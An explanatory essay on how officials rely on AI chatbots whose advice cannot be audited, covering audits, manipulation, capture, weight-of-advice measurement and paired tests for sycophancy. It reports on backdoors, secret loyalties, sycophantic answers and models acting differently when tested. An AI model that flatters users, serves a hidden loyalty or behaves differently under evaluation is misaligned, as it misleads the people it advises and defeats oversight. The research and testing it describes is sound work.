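# Relying on AI advice that cannot be audited: dependence, manipulation and capture

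## What it means to rely on a thinking aid that cannot be inspected

A cognitive augmentation system is a tool that does part of a person's thinking, such as searching, summarising, weighing or drafting. The idea is older than the personal computer. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted computers to help with "formulative thinking", or working out what the problem is, while people set the goals and made the final evaluation. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, hoped to make people, including diplomats and executives, better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems.

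The main thinking aids of this kind today are AI chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary language, and AI agents, which can also use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 1.2 billion consumer users within three years. According to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think-tank commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, offices in the US Congress largely use the same commercial products as the public, for background research, memo drafts, bill summaries and first replies to letters. Some heads of government also consult chatbots.

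People can use such a system without relying on it. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) reserve the word "delegation" for cases where someone takes an AI recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little verification, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than usual. Looking up a background fact does not necessarily count. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common delegation is, because most studies record what people intend or report, and few observe what people do.

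Psychologists measure one part of reliance by how far a person moves from their first judgement towards the advice they hear, as a share of the gap between the two. They call this the weight of advice. If an official guesses that a scheme will cost 40 million, hears 60 million from an adviser and settles on 55 million, the official has moved 15 of the 20 million between the two estimates, a weight of 0.75. A high weight is fine if the advice is good. The worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss problems the machine doesn't flag.

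### The layers behind one answer

Suppose an aide to an energy minister asks a chatbot whether the government should keep subsidising heat pumps or put the money into home insulation. The chatbot replies with a few tidy paragraphs, which several parties have influenced.

The provider is the company or body that trains the AI model and controls its updates. The model first learns patterns from training data, an immense collection of examples drawn largely from the internet. If trade literature on heat pumps outweighs independent field trials in that data, the model's answers may lean towards the trade literature, even if nobody intended it. The provider then fine-tunes the model, training it further by rewarding some kinds of answer and penalising others, often based on human ratings. This stage affects whether the aide gets a firm recommendation or a cautious list of considerations.

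The ministry may deal with an operator instead of the provider. An operator is whoever deploys the model in a product and sets its standing instructions. Here it might be a software firm that sells a research assistant to government departments. Those instructions, together with any from the provider, form the system prompt, which the user normally does not see. The system prompt might tell the model to keep its answers short or to prefer official sources. The product may then run a web search and give the model the pages it finds along with the question.

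Finally, the aide's own wording affects the answer. "Why is the heat pump scheme failing?" is likely to get a different answer from "Is the heat pump scheme working?", partly because of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tilt its answers towards what the user seems to believe or want.

| Layer | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider | The provider; outsiders see what it chooses to disclose |
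| Fine-tuning | The provider, sometimes also the operator | Whoever did it; some providers publish an outline |
| System prompt | The provider and the operator | Each can see its own part; the user normally sees neither |
| Retrieved web pages | The search component selects them; outside authors write them | The user can usually open the cited pages, but not the ones the search passed over |
| Wording of the question | The aide | The aide, but not a minister who reads only the finished memo |

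Wan and colleagues scored how much 13 providers disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 of which concern the inputs to a model, such as data and computing power. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of these 34. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed neither the size of their training data nor its mix of languages and subjects. IBM earned all 34, so the secrecy is at least partly a choice. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition replaced more than half of its indicators and made others stricter, so the drop is poor evidence of how much disclosure declined.

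System prompts are a little more open. Anthropic, IBM and AI21 Labs got full marks in a group of indicators, one of which is whether a company discloses the default prompt for at least one of its channels. But a published default does not show what an operator has written for the product the aide uses.

### Why the person asking cannot check

One obstacle to inspection is that most leading models have closed weights. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns a question into an answer, and only five of the 13 companies released those of their flagship model. Open weights would not solve the aide's problem, though. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that models spread information across billions or trillions of these numbers, and that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a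 particular output, which is why AI systems are commonly described as black boxes. Asking the chatbot to explain itself does not help, because the explanation is produced by the same opaque process.

All 13 companies publish some kind of change log, but Wan and colleagues found that six, including Amazon and Meta, disclose no protocol for naming and retiring versions, which makes it hard for a customer to know which version is running. A product can also change when the model does not, through a new system prompt or a different search tool, so the aide who tested the chatbot carefully in March may be using a different system in April. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

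Answers to the same question also vary from run to run. Suppose the system favours insulation in 70 per cent of runs and heat pumps in the rest. An aide who asks once gets one confident answer and no sign that the other exists. Asking ten times would estimate the true share only to within about 28 percentage points either way. Asking a hundred times would narrow that to about nine, but few people with a memo due that day will do so.

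The hardest obstacle is that the aide has no independent answer to compare with the chatbot's. The aide can check the arithmetic, but may not learn for ten years, if ever, whether insulation would have been the better use of the money, because the government will not run both policies on the same houses. A colleague's second opinion helps only if the colleague has not asked the same chatbot the same question.

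### Black-box and white-box audits

Specialists can do more than the aide, and how much more depends on their access. A black-box audit tests a system only by putting questions to it and reading the answers. A white-box audit uses the model's internal parameters, and some definitions also include its training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes training data, documentation and deployment details separately, as "outside-the-box" access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. It is therefore worth asking whether the auditors in any "full access" audit saw the training data.

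Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing to judging software without reading its source code. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and their guesses affect the result. Black-box tests do not reliably find backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a hidden trigger, such as a certain phrase or date, appears. A developer who knows the test questions can also patch those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors with access to the weights can search for failures systematically, study the model's internal workings, and retrain it to see whether dormant capabilities appear.

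There is still a case for black-box testing, which examines a system without seeing inside it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and auditors can query an AI system as often as they like. The paper also calls the results guaranteed to be faithful to behaviour in practice. That now looks too strong, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. Black-box testing is therefore much better at showing that a fault exists than at showing that there are none.

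Companies object that giving auditors deeper access exposes trade secrets and could help attackers. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they want on a model without being able to copy its parameters. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. When developers granted more access, they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

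### Inherited error, manipulation and capture

The aide's answer can go wrong in at least three ways, and each requires different evidence. People often speak of them as a single danger, "biased AI".

Inherited error occurs when a system passes on a mistake or bias from its training data, fine-tuning or sources, and the user adopts it, without anyone intending this. In the heat pump case, the chatbot might repeat a running-cost estimate that was right before electricity prices changed, because hundreds of old web pages still carry it. Political slant, a consistent lean in a system's answers towards one political side whoever is asking, can also arise unintentionally.

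Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing a person towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, in contrast to honest argument, which the person can weigh and endorse. They also discuss manipulative effects that nobody planned, but when judging an adviser it is clearer to treat those as errors and reserve "manipulation" for deliberate influence. The manipulator could be the provider, the operator or an outsider who plants web pages for the search tool to find. In one experiment in their review, 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30 per cent noticed the slant. A more durable form of manipulation is a secret loyalty, which is a concealed disposition trained into a model to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation.

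Capture occurs when a decision maker's choices come to serve whoever controls something the decision maker depends on. Suppose a ministry has used one provider's system for drafting and archive search for five years. Its staff have become worse at doing the work unaided (skill loss), and moving to another system would mean spending money and time and losing work (a switching cost). If the minister then has to consider a bill to regulate that provider, this dependence is a reason to favor lenient rules, even if every answer the system gave was accurate.

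The companies that make AI models can also be dependent on others. A commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation observes that they need export licences, contracts and regulatory goodwill from the US executive. A company might therefore shade its models towards the executive's preferences without being asked, and Congress uses those same models. This is an argument from incentives, and the commentary gives no example of it happening.

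The three can look identical to the aide. An answer that understates the benefits of insulation might come from outdated data, from an operator with a heat pump manufacturer among its clients, or from a provider eager to please a government that has publicly committed itself to heat pumps. Checking answers against known facts will expose an outdated figure, but not whether someone intended the error. Capture may leave no trace in the answers, so an investigator has to read the contracts and ask what would happen if the service stopped tomorrow.

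### The comparison with human advisers

Human advisers have the same failings. They misremember figures, tell ministers what they want to hear and hope for a job in industry afterwards, and nobody can inspect their thinking either. It would be unfair to judge AI advice against a perfect adviser when the realistic alternative is often no adviser. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that AI advice can widen access to expertise, improve poor decisions and raise options people would otherwise have missed.

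They still think that reliance on a doctor or lawyer is partial, open to challenge and backed by professional liability, whereas reliance on a chatbot may become total, largely impossible to challenge and unaccountable. The point about accountability is stronger than the one about challenge, because a user can ask a chatbot for the opposing case and get it in seconds. But many political advisers have never been held accountable for their advice either.

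The larger change comes when one system advises many people. Suppose a hundred town councils face the same decision. If each has its own adviser, who is wrong 10 per cent of the time independently of the others, ten councils on average will decide badly. If they all use one system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the average falls to five, but every error affects all the councils at once. The chance that more than half of them go wrong together is practically nil with separate advisers and one in twenty with the shared system. Councils sharing a system also wouldn't see a neighbour decide differently, which is one of the ordinary ways mistakes come to light.

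These numbers are invented, and they make the contrast as sharp as possible. Human advisers' errors are not independent, because advisers attend the same universities and read the same newspapers, while a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call the danger a "monoculture of advice" and regard the outcome as open. They say the size of the danger would depend on how few providers there are, how similar their models' outputs are, how much the systems personalise answers, how varied the questions are, and how closely people follow the advice.

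Manipulating many people is also easier through one AI product than through separate human advisers. Anyone who wanted to sway a hundred councils through their advisers would have to win over a hundred people, any of whom might reveal the attempt, whereas a single edit to a system prompt reaches every user of the product by the next morning. A provider can correct a fault for everyone in the same way. An auditor can also ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, changing only the minister's party, which no human adviser would tolerate.

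## Finding out how far the system's advice moves decisions

A slanted or faulty chatbot does little damage in an office where staff ignore its advice. Anyone judging whether reliance is safe should therefore first list the points in a decision where the system's advice is used, then measure how much that advice changes the outcome.

Staff may use the system to choose which problems deserve attention, summarise evidence, list options, draft text or recommend a choice. The first few uses are easy to overlook because people don't think of them as advice. If the aide in the heat pump case asks for the main options and the chatbot lists only heat pumps and insulation, the minister may never consider district heating. The minister may then reject the chatbot's recommendation and feel entirely independent of the chatbot.

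To measure how far the system's advice moves their decisions, people have to write down what they think before they consult it. What they should write depends on what they are using the system for.

| Use | Write down beforehand | Compare afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | The problems the office would tackle first | Which problems rose, appeared or dropped out |
| Summarising | A reader's own notes on a few of the documents | Points that only the notes or only the summary contain |
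| Listing options | The options staff thought of unaided | Options gained, and options nobody mentioned again |
| Drafting | A short outline of the position | Changes of substance, and borrowed wording |
| Recommending | A provisional choice, with a number if possible | How far the choice or number moved |

Public evidence about governments falls well short of this. It mostly shows that someone used a chatbot, and sometimes what for.

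### What is known about use in government

The fullest account of how a minister uses chatbots concerns Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that he told the newspaper *Die Zeit* he uses AI chatbots, in particular Claude, often for one to two hours a day, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks it over and tries again, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation based in Germany and Switzerland, then filed an information request for his prompts. The ministry replied that Wildberger had not used chatbots in his role as digital minister. Both statements can be true only if structuring his thoughts about policy falls outside that role. The chatbot's influence on his decisions is also hard to measure,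 because he consults it before he has reached a first judgement that anyone could record.

Ulf Kristersson described a narrower use in 2025, when he was Sweden's prime minister. He said he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for a second opinion, including what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Kristersson's spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into the tools, according to Jacobs in *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots*. Asking for the opposite view is one of the safer uses, since it can add options. But Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, warned that the more Kristersson relied on AI for simple things, the greater the risk of overconfidence in it. If Dignum is right, a test should find that people's final judgements move closer to the advice over the months, even when the advice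 gets no better.

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has described trying an AI tool, which he did not name, on a planned pension law and being astonished by what it offered, including specific wording. In Britain, a fellow passenger photographed an aide to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT on a train in November 2026 to rework a speech. New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026), an agency report, relays the government's reply that the aide wanted feedback on a finished draft. None of the chatbot's suggestions reportedly reached the final speech. If that is right, the chatbot had no influence on the text, but the public learned of its use only because of the photograph.

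Inferring influence from use is even harder when a decision was already under way. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Time* account of a December 2025 meeting between Donald Trump and Elon Musk, at which Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Musk's chatbot. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, Grok answered that many would likely celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, celebrations broke out, and officials said he came away thinking Grok was ingenious. But Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, and the account does not include what he expected before he asked. The answer may have changed his mind or only reassured him. One correct forecast is also weak evidence that the next will be correct.

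A match between a policy and a chatbot's output also doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced the policy. In April 2025, observers worked out a simple formula that reproduced many of the new US tariffs, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to "solve" trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the connection unprovable. The formula is simple enough that officials could have come up with it themselves.

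### Registers, information requests and prompt logs

Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom publish registers of AI tools in government. These list systems that public bodies have built or bought, which helps identify the providers. They do not show what an official asked, what the system returned or what happened next, and they need not include an aide's use of a public chatbot. Even the coverage of official tools has gaps. Swiss newspapers have written repeatedly about GovGPT, the federal government's own chatbot, but AlgorithmWatch did not find it on official government websites.

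Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its civil servants, shows how quickly such information goes out of date. In summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, but by October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft had made its Copilot Chat free to many departments. The Cabinet Office was switching to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice had arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants. Anyone who had mapped where Redbox entered decisions would have had to start again within months. Users averaged about five messages a week, roughly as many as Wildberger sends in one session, but that count didn't measure influence, because five messages might be requests to shorten emails or a long exchange about a single budget.

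Information requests can produce evidence closer to the decision. The magazine *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. They included which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small and medium businesses in Britain were slow to adopt AI. The answer to the last question could shape how a minister understands a policy problem, but the list does not show what Kyle did with it. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". In Germany, the research ministry gave AlgorithmWatch much the same answer as the digital ministry had, and the chancellery missed its deadline.

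The records for citizens are much larger. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.30 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them. The definition was broad enough to include asking how a state benefit works. People mostly wanted information, drafts or help with documents, and seldom stated an opinion. After the Associated Press called the 2024 US election for Trump, political conversations in the United States became somewhat more opinionated, emotional and ideologically extreme, while those elsewhere did not.

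These conversations are not a representative sample. Some come from people who agreed to release their data, some from a site for comparing models, and some from users who chose to share a chat publicly. Zu also classified only what the users wrote, so the study cannot show whether the answers changed anyone's mind. It does suggest that tests of a chatbot's influence should cover explanations and drafts, because if those are mostly what citizens want, a test that covers only political arguments will miss most of the occasions on which a chatbot could influence them.

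### Measuring the weight of advice

When a decision comes down to a number, the weight of advice gives a direct measure of movement:

w = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the official's first estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and the final figure is 145, w is 45/60, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the official adopted it fully. People sometimes overshoot the advice or move away from it, which gives values above 1 or below 0. When the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

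*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured how far advice moved the forecasts of 69 participants on a university course, who played city managers in an online game. In each round they forecast a figure such as the number of applications for a municipal grant, saw a recommendation, and forecast again. Each recommendation was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had fixed all the recommended numbers in advance. The average weight participants gave the recommendation was 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert.

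The researchers also fitted a single weight to all the rounds with the same source, and got 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. These figures differ from the averages because an average of individual weights counts every round almost equally, whereas the fitted weight depends more on rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. If someone ignores advice that is 10 away from their first forecast but moves 70 towards advice that is 100 away, the average weight is 0.35 and the fitted weight is about 0.69. The fitted weight may matter more for a government, because advice that differs greatly from the first view is most able to change a decision. The results are not enough to rank the three sources, because the range of uncertainty for the city's AI, 0.42 to 0.79, covered nearly all of the ranges for the other two, and each source came with different tasks.

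When both AI systems gave advice at once, participants gave their own first forecasts a weight of only 0.35, compared with 0.37 for the city's AI and 0.28 for the personal AI. Checking one system at a time could therefore miss how little an official's own first forecast contributes to the final figure.

These weights apply only when people look at the advice. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, distinguish adoption, the choice to consult a system regularly, from reliance, the rate at which people replace their own judgement with its output. They interviewed 16 people in the United States about AI in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One of the four public-sector interviewees thought that decision makers treated AI recommendations as just another piece of information, and that personal stories and past experience usually swayed them more. In the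 city manager game, participants saw the personal AI's advice in 51 per cent of rounds when they had to type a four-character code to see it, but in only 25 per cent when the code had ten characters. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw it in a round that required a code. An official who consults a system on half of all decisions, and gives its advice a weight of 0.4, moves on average a fifth of the way towards that advice. The figure will be higher if people consult the system mainly when they are unsure, since they are then likely to give its advice more weight.

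Human advisers may change their advice in response to the chatbot's. Liu and Sinchaisri modelled an adviser who can predict the chatbot's recommendation by asking it the same question. Suppose the adviser believes the right figure is 120, and expects the minister to average the adviser's recommendation with the chatbot's 160. The adviser can bring the minister to 120 by recommending 80. But if the minister doesn't consult the chatbot that day, the minister is left with 80. In the model, the adviser can offset the chatbot completely if the minister always consults it, and has nothing to offset if the minister never does, but can't offset it reliably if the minister consults it only sometimes. In that last case the chatbot would distort the human advice as well, and measuring how much weight the minister gives the chatbot would not reveal this.

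### Influence that the weight does not capture

Another weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that people also change their minds without advice. In the city manager game, the average error fell in every part of the experiment after participants saw advice. In the first part, it fell from 69.4 to 45.6. Some of that improvement could have come from a second look at the task. A comparison group that gets no advice would separate the two effects, and an office could create one by choosing at random which memos staff prepare with the system.

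*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included a group that received no advice, and used real money. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT and some with another participant. Participants found the chatbot much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, yet average donations were about £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. How convincing people find advice may therefore be a poor measure of how much it influences them. The data are compatible with the chatbot having no effect, but also with it lowering average donations by up to about £10 compared with no advice.

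The conversations suggest one reason for the small effect. When asked directly for its own decision, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the model adapted to the views of the person it was talking to. Advice that agrees with someone's first view cannot move it, so it has little or no measurable weight. It could still matter if it makes a doubtful minister certain, so it is worth recording people's confidence as well as their answers, both before and after the advice.

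Chatbots can also influence what people write without changing any number. In an experiment described in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with a chatbot and then wrote advice about it. Their advice was closer, in both words and meaning, to the chatbot's messages in their own conversation than to its messages in someone else's conversation about the same dilemma. A ministry's draft may therefore carry a chatbot's framing even if an official typed every word. Comparing the draft with an outline written before the conversation is a better test of this than asking who wrote it.

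The first judgement may not be fully independent, because it may come from a colleague who used the same chatbot or from someone whose unaided judgement has weakened after years of using one. In either case, the measured weight will understate how much the office depends on the system.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias measure misplaced reliance directly, by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong and counting how often they follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public did identification tasks with the help of an AI system. When the system was wrong on an easy item, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the public in 18.2 per cent. As future military officers, the cadets are closer to officials than most research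 participants are, but they were not deciding on a policy or answering to a minister.

Other research with professionals has found similar results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks from their own field, and where such experts did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that people in many of the earlier experiments had no reason to check the AI's advice.

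Officials have reasons to check the advice, but they may lack the time. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. The survey adds that predictions about the future can make this bias worse because they are harder to judge. A minister who asks how voters will respond to a tax is asking for such a prediction. The cadets' low rate on easy items is therefore weak evidence that ministers will catch errors in policy advice.

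### When reliance pays

Whether a weight of 0.75 is wise depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose an official's own estimates are right on average but scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 20. The AI system's estimates scatter less, with a standard deviation of 10, but they may also have a bias, meaning that they are too high or too low by a fixed amount. The official's final estimate combines the two, with weight w on the system and 1 − w on the official's own view. If the two sets of random errors are independent, the average squared error is

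(w × bias)² + w² × 100 + (1 − w)² × 400

The square root of this is the typical error. With w = 0.75, the second and third terms are 56.25 and 25, which add up to 81.25. A bias of 5 adds 14.06, making the typical error about 9.8, less than half of the official's unaided 20. This is slightly below the 10 of an unbiased system working alone, because the official's errors and the system's partly cancel. A bias of 30 adds 506.25 instead, raising the typical error to 24.2, so the official would do better without advice. The advice stops reducing the typical error when the bias reaches about 24.

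The table gives the typical error for other weights.

| Weight of advice | Bias 0 | Bias 5 | Bias 15 | Bias 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reliance) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.4 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| 0.75 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 14.4 | 24.2 |
| 1 (full reliance) | 10.0 | 11.2 | 18.0 | 31.6 |

An official who lowers the weight from 0.75 to 0.4 raises the error from 9.8 to 12.8 when the system has little bias, but the advice then remains helpful up to a bias of about 39. Refusing all advice is the worst choice in the table unless the bias is large and the official relies heavily on the advice. This is the main argument for using AI advice even when nobody can audit it, and it is strong wherever the system is more accurate than the person.

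Assuming independent errors makes the system look somewhat better than it is. An official who has read the same reports that shaped the model's answers will tend to err in the same direction as the model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error at a weight of 0.75 and a bias of 5 rises from 9.8 to 11.5, still far below 20.

A more serious problem is that the bias may vary between decisions. If a system were 30 too high every time, officials who saw the outcomes would soon learn to correct for it. Someone who wanted to steer a government would do better to tamper with only a few answers. Suppose the bias is 5 in nine decisions out of ten and 30 in the tenth, and the official always gives the advice a weight of 0.75. The typical error over all ten decisions is about 12, compared with 20 for the official unaided, but on the steered decision it is 24.2. A good average record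 is therefore not enough reason to give the system the same weight on a question in which its provider or operator has a stake.

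## Testing for errors and for answers that bend to the person asking

Measuring a system's bias normally requires knowing the right answer, which officials seldom do. But they can spot inconsistent advice without knowing which answer is right. If a chatbot tells one minister that the evidence favours heat pumps and another that the same evidence favours insulation, at least one of them has received bad advice.

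### The paired test

A paired test checks whether an AI's conclusion depends on a detail that should not matter, such as who is asking, which minister will read the brief, or which organisation is cited for an argument. The tester asks the same question twice, changing only that detail, and records whether the conclusion changes. The tester repeats this with many questions and counts the reversals.

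Suppose an office runs 200 pairs, each on a different policy question, and the two versions in each pair name ministers from different parties. The conclusion reverses in 24 pairs, or 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 8 to 17 per cent. Small tests are much less informative. If an office finds no reversals in 20 pairs, its system could still reverse its conclusion in up to about 14 per cent of cases.

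Some reversals would have happened anyway, because a chatbot's answers vary from run to run. A system that favours insulation in 70 per cent of runs will contradict itself in 42 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) even when the two questions are identical. The office should also run identical pairs for comparison. If 16 of 200 identical pairs (8 per cent) reverse, the difference between 8 and 12 per cent is small enough to be due to chance.

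The direction of the reversals is more informative. Random reversals should favour the named minister's party about half the time. If 21 of the 24 do, the probability of a split this lopsided arising by chance is about 3 in 10,000.

Testers need some judgement to decide which differences between answers to ignore. A brief for a newcomer can reasonably be longer and simpler than one for a specialist, so the tester should compare the conclusions and the stated confidence, not the wording. The question must also ask for an assessment, because someone who requests the best case for a policy should get a one-sided answer.

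The user's account may also reveal who is asking. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* describes a study that accounted for this by putting voters' questions to Google's AI both in a private browsing session and through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. A ministry that runs its paired test only from a fresh account could miss any effect of the minister's own account history on the answers.

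### Changing the reader, the source or the purpose

AlgorithmWatch ran some small tests of this kind, with prompts like those its researchers expected officials to write. In one, a policy analyst is preparing for a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation, and the offices of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, and Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, have emailed for help. Both offices ask what the evidence "most strongly supports" and want the reply to acknowledge uncertainties. The chatbot replied to Esken's office that the evidence better supported strong regulation, and to Merz's office that it better supported caution about sweeping regulation. It gave both conclusions with medium confidence.

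The analyst could compare the two replies, but if each office had asked its own chatbot, neither would have seen the other's answer. The example does not show what caused the reversal, because the emails differed in more than party. Esken's email expressed the worry that dominant firms would entrench their power without rules, while Merz's expressed the worry that rules would favour firms with large compliance departments. The prompt also included an instruction to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. A cleaner test would use four emails, pairing each party with each worry. If the conclusion followed the worry whoever signed the email, the party label would not be the cause of the reversal.

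In another test, AlgorithmWatch asked the chatbot to rate the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The argument scored 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to KOF, an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation. The chatbot gave the lower score because the foundation has long opposed nuclear power, which made the attribution implausible. AlgorithmWatch calls this coherence bias and notes that many people would reason the other way, since an argument that has persuaded an opponent may be unusually good. A reader who can't check an argument may reasonably give some weight to its source, but the chatbot only had some grounds for suspecting a false attribution, which has no bearing on whether the argument is strong.

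These tests were small, and similar changes sometimes had no such effect. Sometimes the chatbot pointed out that it was being asked to support a particular presumption. The examples show that a conclusion can change in this way, but not how often it does.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, provides better numbers on how the purpose of a question affects the answer. Okumura gave four leading models six descriptions of organisations that had adopted AI, each containing a correlation that did not prove a cause. In one, firms that used AI had cut labour costs by 15 per cent on average, but they may also have differed from other firms in size and industry. The models named a specific alternative explanation, or some stronger reason for doubt, in 92 to 100 per cent of answers when the prompt asked for an academic examination of the data, but in only 7 to 18 per cent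 when it asked for advice on a management decision.

That gap overstates the problem, because the academic prompt explicitly asked about causal relationships. Better evidence comes from the follow-up to the management advice, in which Okumura asked the models to reconsider their judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships" without mentioning any particular flaw. The share of answers with a proper caveat rose to between 73 and 100 per cent. The models could evidently produce the caveats, but seldom did so without such a prompt.

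The phrasing of the management question also mattered. When one scenario used the question "How should we judge this?", three of the four models included the caveat in all ten runs. The other five scenarios requested a recommendation or help explaining one, and only one of the 200 answers included the caveat. All six scenarios concerned AI at work, and an AI model scored the answers, although Okumura agreed with 90 per cent of its scores in a blind check of 50. Even so, asking how to judge the evidence before asking how to present it is an easy precaution.

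### Does flattery drive people to extremes?

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the common fear that a sycophantic chatbot will push its users further in whatever direction they already lean. About 1,500 adults in the United States each did ten tasks, drawn from 30 kinds of decision that included sharing money with a stranger, investing savings, forecasting a company's earnings and rating a policy that would raise incomes but also cause inflation. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first spent about three minutes with a chatbot. In some conversations, the researchers prompted the chatbot to act like an ordinary consumer chatbot, and in others to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

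Even the ordinary version was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that fitted the user's leaning, and about 62 per cent of its arguments were on the user's side. Yet it mostly brought people's choices closer together. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about one standard deviation apart, and talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though many of the individual effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Conlon and Schwardmann had also asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people's choices further apart.

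Users probably converged because they learned something. A chatbot that tilts 62 to 38 still gives a fair number of opposing arguments, and users converged more when it gave more of them and when it stated more facts. Participants who had talked to the ordinary chatbot were also somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

The deliberately sycophantic version, however, was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that fitted the user's leaning, and with that version choices no longer converged. They were no further apart than without a chatbot, so the flattery seems to have cancelled out the benefit of the information. Conlon and Schwardmann tried the opening messages on 102 other models, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments. None was as one-sided as the deliberately sycophantic version, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in one-sidedness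 since 2024. Participants also found the sycophantic version slightly less useful than the ordinary one, which suggests that companies have little to gain from more flattery.

This makes a general slide into extremism much less plausible, at least for ordinary chatbots and ordinary decisions. But the experiment used short conversations about unfamiliar tasks, mostly with small sums at stake, so it does not show what happens when a minister spends months discussing a policy on which their career depends. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe an earlier study in which people became less willing to repair a personal conflict after talking to a chatbot designed to be sycophantic. That study compared it with a chatbot designed to push back, so it does not show whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than none.

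Convergence is not always an improvement, because a system that drew everyone towards the same wrong answer would also produce it. Participants became more accurate on questions with a correct answer, which is evidence against this, but many political decisions have no correct answer. They also became more confident that they had decided correctly, including on matters of taste or values, where nobody could say whether they had.

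### What the tilt costs the user

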